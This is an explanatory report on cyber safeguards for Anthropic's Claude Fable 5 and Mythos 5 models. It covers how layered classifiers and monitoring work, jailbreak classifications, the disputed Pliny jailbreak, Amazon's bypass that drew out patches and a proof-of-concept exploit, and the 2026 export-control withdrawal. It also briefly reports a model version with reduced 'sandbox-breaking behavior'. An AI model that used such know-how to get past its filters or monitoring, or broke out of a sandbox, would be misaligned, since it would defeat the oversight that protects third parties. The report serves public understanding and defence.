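# Can frontier AI models be made unjailbreakable, and what do cyber safeguards cost defenders?

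## How cyber-capable models are safeguarded and what counts as a jailbreak

Cyber safeguards are measures that artificial intelligence (AI) developers take to stop people from using their models to attack computer systems. They include training models to refuse harmful requests, automated filters, monitoring and limits on access. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should have prevented. Both became more important in April 2026, when Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, judged a new model too capable at hacking to release to the public.

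On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with heavy safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with its cyber safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing. Three days later a US export-control order led the company to withdraw both until 1 July. People have argued since then about whether anyone can build a model that nobody can jailbreak, and about what software defenders lose when safeguards block them too. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic and other developers, who have a commercial stake in how these questions are answered.

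### A flaw, an exploit and a patch

Suppose a small shop runs a website where customers download their invoices, and the address of each invoice ends in a number. Before sending an invoice, the program checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to that visitor. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. A customer who changes 1041 to 1042 in the address sees a stranger's name and purchases. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, here a short script that counts through the numbers and saves every invoice. A patch corrects the flaw, here with one added line that compares the invoice's owner with the visitor.

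The shop's programmer and a thief both have to find the missing check, one to write the patch and the other to write the script. Such dual use, where the same skill or answer serves legitimate and harmful ends, is common in security work. Even the patch is dual use, because it shows attackers a flaw that remains in shops that have yet to install it. Anthropic gives this as a reason for stopping Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically while allowing it to find many kinds of vulnerability.

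Flaws in mature software are much harder to find and use than this one, and the strongest models of 2026 can do both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to build an exploit from a set of crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. It produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), while Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, managed 8.8%. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known vulnerability from a description of it, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. On these figures, the two models differ more in turning a flaw into a working attack than in locating a flaw that has been described to them.

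The tests make attacks look somewhat easier than they would be in practice. The Firefox trials left out the browser's process sandbox, one of its main defences. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos 5 could complete an attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, but the network had no human defenders, and no model that AISI tested had completed a similar one with basic protections added. Capability has kept rising since. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the November version rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own benchmark. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said it roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures.

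### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user of Fable 5 pastes in the shop's code and asks for a script that downloads every customer's invoice. Several safeguards are meant to keep the user from getting that script. Because none is reliable alone, developers combine them so that a single failure is not enough to cause harm, an approach known as defence in depth.

Access controls are the first safeguard, but they do little for Fable 5, since anyone can open an account and use it. Access to Mythos is more tightly controlled. This arrangement was still in place in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model with two names, and organisations doing beneficial work in security or biomedicine can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version.

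As the next safeguard, Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests. A model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other reply, so it can take the whole conversation into account, but different wording or a different account of the user's purpose can change the reply. For example, the user with the invoice script may claim to own the shop, and some users who make that claim are telling the truth.

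A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it rates as harmful, whether or not the main model would refuse. Fable 5 screens conversations in two stages. First, a lightweight detector called a probe checks all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text). Whatever the probe flags goes to a second language model that Anthropic trained for the purpose, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. The second model needs more compute, so it runs only on flagged traffic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the current filtering system catches bad prompts more reliably and at a much lower cost.

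To train these classifiers, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its rules on cyber use and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It also added attacks from its own automated red-teamers, which are programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses. The company weighted the data towards long tasks in which the model uses software tools on its own, because it regards those as the route to widespread abuse.

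The classifiers check both what the user asks and what the model produces. A blunt request for every customer's invoice would probably be flagged at once. A request that reads like ordinary website testing might pass, but the classifiers could still catch the answer, a script that loops through other people's records. In long tasks, the warning signs can take a while to build up. When Anthropic ran Fable 5's safeguards on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but the block came after 27 turns on average, when the model had already done some of the work. 10a Labs, one of the outside firms that tested the classifiers, found that they detected risky keywords and also the overall pattern of an operation once enough of its pieces appeared together.

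When the classifiers are triggered, Opus 4.8 writes the reply instead and the user is notified of the switch, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). An honest programmer who wants the invoice bug fixed loses little, since Opus 4.8 can surely add one missing check. An attacker gets a model that was already publicly available and has its own cyber safeguards. At launch, the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes people who draft letters and fill in spreadsheets, so it gives almost no indication of how often security engineers trigger the classifiers. In November, Fable 5.2 still switched to Opus 4.8 for cyber requests, although Anthropic had newer Opus models by then.

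The last layer is data retention, which helps detect misuse after the fact. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability, including traffic from business customers and traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms. It says that it does not train models on this data, logs every case of human access, and deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases. Retention lets investigators find misuse that no single exchange reveals. Somebody who obtains the invoice script through ten harmless-looking requests (request segmentation) leaves ten records that an investigator can read together. The same records help the company find and correct wrongful blocks. The requirement conflicts with the wishes of business customers who want no data kept. In September, Anthropic introduced enterprise safeguards that it says give equivalent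 protection while still letting it police misuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Since June, Anthropic has also run what it calls self-assessment. After each answer, the system prompts Claude to rate the conversation for possible harm, and the user never sees the rating. Self-assessment sends conversations for investigation but doesn't block anything by itself. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Fable 5 it picks out 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because these figures compare self-assessment with another classifier, they don't count harm that both systems miss.

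Other developers use similar safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) lists refusal training, monitoring across products, and three responses to activity that looks unsafe: blocking the output, routing the prompt to a safer or less capable model, or escalating to enforcement. Automated systems and human reviewers both handle enforcement, considering how severe the misuse was and whether the user has done it before.

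### Thresholds and the safety margin

A classifier in effect scores each request for how harmful it looks, and the developer chooses the threshold, which is the score at which blocking starts. Because the classifier can be wrong, a lower threshold misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones.

Stopping a few more attacks can mean blocking many more legitimate requests. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a classifier receives 100,000 requests about code in a day and that 100 of them come from attackers. With a high threshold, it blocks 80 attacks and 200 legitimate requests. With a lower one, it blocks 99 attacks and 3,000 legitimate requests. The lower threshold stops 19 more attacks but adds 2,800 false positives (legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks), and one attack still gets through. Because attacks are so rare, about 97% of the blocked requests are now legitimate,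 even though the classifier lets 97% of legitimate requests pass.

Anthropic deliberately favors the lower threshold. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The biology filter, which also sends requests to Opus 4.8, was so strict in the first days that Understanding AI's writer lost access to Fable 5 for one reply after asking "What is protein?"

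The margin can also limit the harm from jailbreaks, and this second use matters more for the argument over them. Most bypasses move the boundary a little and in one place. That small shift would expose something dangerous if the boundary sat right at the edge of the dangerous material, but if a wide band of harmless requests lies in between, it exposes only more of that band. A user who gets past the classifier then gains something like a list of bugs that other tools could have found.

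Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1, the September version, because the model had become more capable in security work. It also reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true because Anthropic counted a blocked use as a false positive only if it had not intended to block it. Harmless requests that fall within the margin are still blocked but aren't counted, so the lower figure doesn't mean that fewer harmless requests were blocked overall.

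A developer can reduce the number of blocks by raising the classifier's threshold, which lets more attacks through, or by training a classifier to distinguish harmful and legitimate requests more accurately, which doesn't have to. Anthropic claims the second kind of improvement for Fable 5.2. It reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing and describes the safeguards as equally robust. If both claims hold up, developers still face a trade-off between reducing blocks and stopping attacks at any given time, but better classifiers can make it less severe.

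### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

When a model has several layers of safeguards, "getting past the safeguards" can mean different things. A user may get the model to answer a request that its training should have made it refuse, but the classifiers are still running and can block the answer. Or a user may get a request past the classifiers that should have triggered them, but that alone does not show what the model produced in response.

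Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak produces output that stays within the safety margin. In the shop's case, the model might point out the missing ownership check when the filter should have sent the question to Opus 4.8. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. It can be harmful, since it might produce a working exploit for one program and then fail on the next. Anthropic usually rates narrow jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity, because the attacker has to start again for each new task. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of prohibited behaviour. It is the most worrying kind because a real intrusion takes many steps, and the attacker doesn't have to find a new jailbreak for each one.

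Anthropic's documents from June 2026 differ slightly on how broad a jailbreak must be to count as universal. The launch announcement defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user interact with the model "as if its safeguards were not present". The system card defines it as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks, and the post on redeployment as one that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. A technique that unblocked all cyber tasks but left the biology filters in place would meet the second and third definitions but not the first.

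Before Fable 5 launched, AISI's testers developed a jailbreak that fell between narrow and universal. It first got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The testers then extended it until it sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get the model to complete a long one. Anthropic described this as progress towards a universal jailbreak. A stricter critic could say that a method that works across several domains, one question at a time, is already broad. This jailbreak lacked depth on long tasks, which the narrow-to-universal scale does not measure separately.

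### The Pliny dispute

These distinctions decided an argument within days of the launch. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous red-teamer known for AI jailbreaks, announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5 with an elaborate prompting method that used several AI agents. They posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. They also published what they said was the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user's message.

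Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's claim that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing past its conversational refusals, a weakness of nearly all language models, but had not affected the independent classifiers. Anthropic also said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained general information from public sources. In its view, a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said a wider review of recent usage had found no evidence of anyone doing that.

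Both sides can be right, depending on what counts as a jailbreak. If it is any prompting that makes a model do what one of its safeguards should have prevented, then talking Fable 5 out of its refusals counts, since Anthropic lists refusal training among its layers of defence. If a jailbreak has to defeat the classifiers and also deliver dangerous help, Pliny's screenshots do not show one. The factual disagreement is only about which model wrote which answers and how much those answers would help anyone. On both points the public has only Anthropic's word, and Anthropic had a product to defend. Its account of which model wrote the answers is at least plausible, because flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, and a screenshot of the reply could easily be mistaken for Fable 5's.

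Anthropic's later writing is hard to reconcile with its flat denial. In July it defined jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, without requiring that the result be dangerous. It also published a draft severity scale whose lowest level is for findings that give an attacker nothing new. If Anthropic described Pliny's examples correctly, they would most naturally be rated on that scale as a jailbreak of no severity. The system prompt is irrelevant to the dispute, because Anthropic says that it does not try to keep such prompts secret and publishes them itself.

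### Three meanings of "unjailbreakable"

The word "unjailbreakable" is ambiguous in the same ways. Taken literally, it means that no bypass of any kind exists, so nobody can talk the model out of a refusal and not even a harmless request can slip through the margin. No developer here claims that. Anthropic calls full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model, and OpenAI says that no system can guarantee it will prevent all cyber misuse without severely affecting defensive uses. Under this literal definition, Pliny's screenshots would be enough to show that Fable 5 is not unjailbreakable, if at least one of them came from that model.

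A weaker meaning of "unjailbreakable" is that no universal bypass exists. Minor and narrow jailbreaks may turn up every week, but no single technique opens the whole range of prohibited work. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. That was after only three weeks, for most of which the model was offline, and the company does not present it as a guarantee. At launch, it had written that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is also likely impossible.

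In the third, economic meaning, bypasses exist but none is worth an attacker's time and money. A jailbreak is worthwhile only if the jailbroken model does more for the attacker than existing tools, and if that extra gain outweighs the time and money spent finding the technique, making it work, and replacing it each time the developer blocks it. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, scores roughly these quantities. It covers how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can get hold of it. A technique that takes an attacker no further than existing tools is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other three factors.

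A model can become safer or less safe in this sense without changing. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it that month would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. How safe a model is also depends on the attacker, since a state intelligence service can devote weeks of expert effort to a jailbreak and a petty thief cannot.

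This economic sense is the closest to Anthropic's stated goal, which is to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Anthropic expects Fable 5's classifiers to hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Several days is not long for a determined group, so the goal depends at least as much on how quickly the company notices an attack and fixes the weakness as on the classifiers.

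## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched it off on the night of 12 June, after the US government ordered restrictions on access to it because of a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic considered the finding minor, but officials treated it as a national security threat and kept the order in force for 18 days.

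### How Amazon's findings reached the White House

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its researchers were testing Fable 5 within days of the launch. When they found a way past the safeguards, Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The government learned of the finding on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They urged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because attacks using it could damage the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models.

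That version comes from people familiar with Amazon and makes the disclosure look almost accidental. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate disclosure, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. Four days after the call, Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* that it was still unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards.

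A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of Fable 5's launch date several times and that nobody objected. Anthropic says it had explicit approval to deploy the model, but its own statement is the only evidence for this.

### The order of 12 June

Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. A source at the company described less discussion, saying that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Anthropic left the models up and argued its case. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

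Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a News Times reprint of Bloomberg's story, quotes its wording. Anthropic now needed a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

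The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as customers abroad, because US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export", even if that person is in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

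Peter Swire, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who advised two earlier administrations, told Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* that officials' "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included". He was inferring a motive, but the 1 p.m. demand was for a complete shutdown, according to Anthropic's source.

The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and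 Russia. However, the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Somebody who types questions into Fable 5 never receives the model. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

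### What the bypass did

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security firm Luta Security. In her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report. She has advised the government on cybersecurity and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but she reviewed the report at Anthropic's request.

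According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with published vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. They got Fable 5 to read the code and fix it. The patches also showed where the vulnerabilities were. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts that tested the patches. Moussouris doesn't accept that this was a bypass. Defenders find and fix vulnerabilities and test the patches this way every day, and she considers it the most valuable thing a model can do for them.

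The scripts are harder to judge than the patches. To test the repair in the invoice shop, a programmer might write a script that logs in as one customer, requests another customer's invoice and checks that the site refuses. The same script would fetch the invoice from a shop that has not installed the patch. Code that demonstrates a vulnerability this way is called a proof of concept. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* cites several people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the company was worried mainly about Fable 5's ability to write proofs of concept.

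Anthropic's first public account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, was issued on the day of the order and did not mention any such code. It described a demonstration that had identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It called the jailbreak narrow and the order a misunderstanding, and complained that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. On 12 June, Anthropic officials told the administration that the technique did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. In a fuller and less dismissive account on 30 June, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 had identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. The company also accepted that the technique got past the safeguards, but called the behaviour a borderline case that exposed only routine defensive work.

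Anthropic may have learned more in between, since on the first night it wrote only that it believed it had seen the right report. Even so, it left out the detail most relevant to the safeguards' purpose. The phrase "previously known" is also hard to reconcile with Moussouris's description of newly planted flaws, if both were describing the same tests, although flaws planted for a test endanger nobody.

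Neither account describes anything that amounts to an attack. Kahn points out that the technique, as Moussouris describes it, did not unlock the ability that made Mythos notable, which is linking several vulnerabilities into a complete intrusion without human help. Anthropic says weaker models could produce everything in the report, including the one demonstration. On this evidence the jailbreak was narrow and probably minor, but the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake, and from a reviewer it selected.

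### Why the government acted

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's first detailed explanation in a post on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had found a way through the barrier between Fable 5 and the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. They then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and would lift them once Anthropic had fixed the fault. Sacks noted that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and argued that a bypass giving access to such a weapon could hardly be minor. He was describing what he believed after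 talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand.

A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). But in both accounts, Anthropic insisted that the problem was minor and left the models online until the letter arrived. If Amazon had already sent Anthropic its findings, the company's complaint that the government gave it no details is weaker.

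The underlying disagreement between officials and Anthropic was about what to measure. An administration official told Axios that other developers' models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. Officials were considering what the model could do without its filter and what might get past the filter next time, while Anthropic was considering what had got past it so far, which was little. On the officials' view, even a small breach with harmless output is worrying because it casts doubt on the filter. Anthropic's view is more reasonable if the safety margin works as the company says.

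Officials also had reasons unrelated to Fable 5's filters to distrust Anthropic. Citing *The Washington Post*, Herrera and Nolan report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic's side says that it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked, and the firm that other news reports named has denied any link to China. The White House told Axios that it first threatened export controls over this affair, a couple of weeks before the Amazon report. The *Post* reports that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

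Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed source who said the government issued the order partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. If these reports are right, Amazon's finding gave the government an occasion to act on an existing worry that a better filter would not have removed.

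Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security, explained the order in July testimony to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Pressed on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

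Kessler's answer is hard to reconcile with the dates. Anthropic's side says officials did not object to the launch, which would be odd if they had completed an evaluation that alarmed them before 9 June. If they evaluated the model after the launch, they had only three days to do it. He may have meant a broader judgement about Mythos-level models, formed over the spring, which would match the earlier threats. In S&P Global's account, he gave no findings that would settle this.

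### The return of both models

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, the government insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which would make the model literally "unjailbreakable". By the end of that week the two sides were reportedly working on a more modest goal, a shared way to judge when a jailbreak poses a serious danger. Meanwhile, nearly 150 security professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

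Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

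The version without cyber safeguards returned four days before the government cleared Fable 5, the heavily filtered version. That order makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model. They could read a list of the organisations approved to use the unfiltered version, whereas Fable 5 would be open to anyone with an account and its safety depended on the filter. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had produced "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, but Axios could not establish how the company had met the original concerns.

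On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a post on X, quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". If the government had really asked for a model that nobody could jailbreak, it accepted much less. Users worldwide regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Access to Mythos 5 remained limited, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its wider group of American and foreign partners.

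### The repaired classifier

As the technical part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to recognise and block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8.

The 99% figure applies to one technique, which Anthropic already knew about when it trained the classifier. It doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a different technique or a determined attempt to adapt this one. The figure is also a rate per attempt. If attempts were independent and exactly 99% failed, someone who made 100 would have a 63% chance of at least one success, though the 99 or so blocked attempts would give the company many chances to detect the activity through its monitoring.

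Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* describes the switch to Opus 4.8 for some of this work as temporary, while the company refines the filter. The announcement doesn't say how large the increase is, so outsiders could not weigh it against the benefit. Moussouris had predicted in June that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed and any attempt would weaken the model for defence. If Anthropic's figure for blocking the technique is right, she was too pessimistic about a fix, but she was right that it would weaken the model for defence.

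The block rate also overstates the new classifier's benefit. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 can identify the same vulnerabilities, so a person who triggers the classifier may get much the same help from the older model, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards prevent it. The repair does more to restore the barrier around Fable 5, which was arguably what the government wanted, than to keep this information from an attacker.

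Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for this, with no CAISI document to check. *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, a newsletter from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, mentions reports that officials told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, which would explain the lack of a document. Lutnick's approval of Fable 5 is consistent with a favourable result but doesn't confirm the wording. If CAISI did think so highly of the old safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony, in which he named CAISI when asked who had assessed the risk.

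### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic published four commitments with the announcement. It will give government testers early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its own engineers to help the testers. It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and hand over the new safeguards for independent testing. It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research. It will also work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary, industry-wide security standard.

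The company also promised to staff its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and opened a programme for outside researchers to submit suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It began drafting the severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so the company that reported the jailbreak has a part in deciding how future ones are rated.

Lutnick described the agreement more broadly than Anthropic did. He wrote in his letter, which Reuters saw, that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to tell the government of "any malicious activity" (*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, The Straits Times). Anthropic's own text covers only significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns. Lutnick also wrote that the company would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models,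 which could mean anything from sharing a launch date to asking permission to launch.

It is equally unclear how binding the promises are. The 2 June executive order, which Kessler described as the current framework, sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not use the scheme.

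## Four positions on what safeguards should achieve

The agreement that brought Fable 5 back did not settle how good a safeguard has to be. Officials had treated a known bypass as reason enough to take the model offline. Anthropic regards bypasses as inevitable and uses filters to try to make them more difficult. Many security professionals object that blocking hurts defenders more than attackers. A fourth view is that developers should decide what to allow based on who is asking. People combine these positions. Anthropic, for example, also wants to let users it has vetted do some of the blocked work.

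### Withholding a model with a known bypass

Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with a filter in front of it, so a large enough hole in the filter would give the public an exceptionally good hacking tool. Whoever finds a hole can tell others how to use it without repeating the work. The victims of the resulting attacks, such as a bank's customers, had no say in the release, while the developer earns money as long as the model stays online. Anyone who accepts these premises has good reason to conclude that a developer who learns of a bypass should fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government should step in if the developer does neither.

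Officials made this case more briefly and mostly anonymously. Its most prominent named advocate is David Sacks, whom Rozenshtein (2026) quotes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only when hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate had failed, in a remark that the privacy association IAPP reprinted.

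Some reports describe a much bigger breach than the one Anthropic acknowledges, but no official has published evidence for it. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos. If that were true, the case for withdrawal would be very strong. But Alex Stamos, a former Facebook chief security officer who spoke to technical staff involved in the dispute, told Axios that Amazon made no such claim. He said nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run, and have it list every security flaw. Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report, also describes something much smaller. Both campaigned against the order, but they are named experts with some direct knowledge.

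Anthropic mainly objects that no model could meet this standard. It wrote on 12 June that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that withdrawing models over them would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government also did not apply the standard to anyone else. CyberScoop points out that the order left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar help with finding and patching vulnerabilities.

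Officials replied that other companies' models had not reached the level of Mythos. The rule would then apply only to models above some threshold of danger, which makes it more workable, but the threshold will not separate Anthropic from its rivals for long. Moussouris expected many other models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months, including foreign models and open-weight models (whose parameters are public, so anyone can run them), neither of which the US government can recall.

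Anthropic accepts that governments should sometimes keep a model off the market. Days before the order, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model that third-party assessment has found "to present unacceptable risks", as Rozenshtein notes. Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours closer scrutiny of AI, told CyberScoop that export restrictions on frontier models may sometimes be warranted if they rest on clear rules and consistent standards. Neither Amodei nor Warner would accept the existence of a bypass alone as sufficient grounds for restricting a model.

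*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum's paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a way to decide which bypasses justify withdrawing a model. Government testers would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and judge it on four points: how many kinds of request it works for, whether it holds up over long tasks, how dangerous the resulting material is, and how many people can obtain the technique. The response could range from a patch, to limiting access to users with verified identities, to cutting off public access. This is the most defensible form of the case for withdrawal, because it still accounts for copying and harm to third parties and drops only the claim that any bypass is sufficient grounds.

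### Making jailbreaks narrow, expensive and short-lived

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published a proof that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat them. Developers can still influence how long an attacker must search for such a prompt and how long it keeps working. Attackers have limited resources, and most will give up or use something else if a jailbreak takes more money or time than it is worth. The sensible goal is therefore a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers’ resources", as Vassilev puts it in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

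Vassilev wants red teams to look for new adversarial prompts continuously, developers to update their guardrails after each discovery, and organisations to prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. He concedes that this may be expensive and calls the expense the price of partial security.

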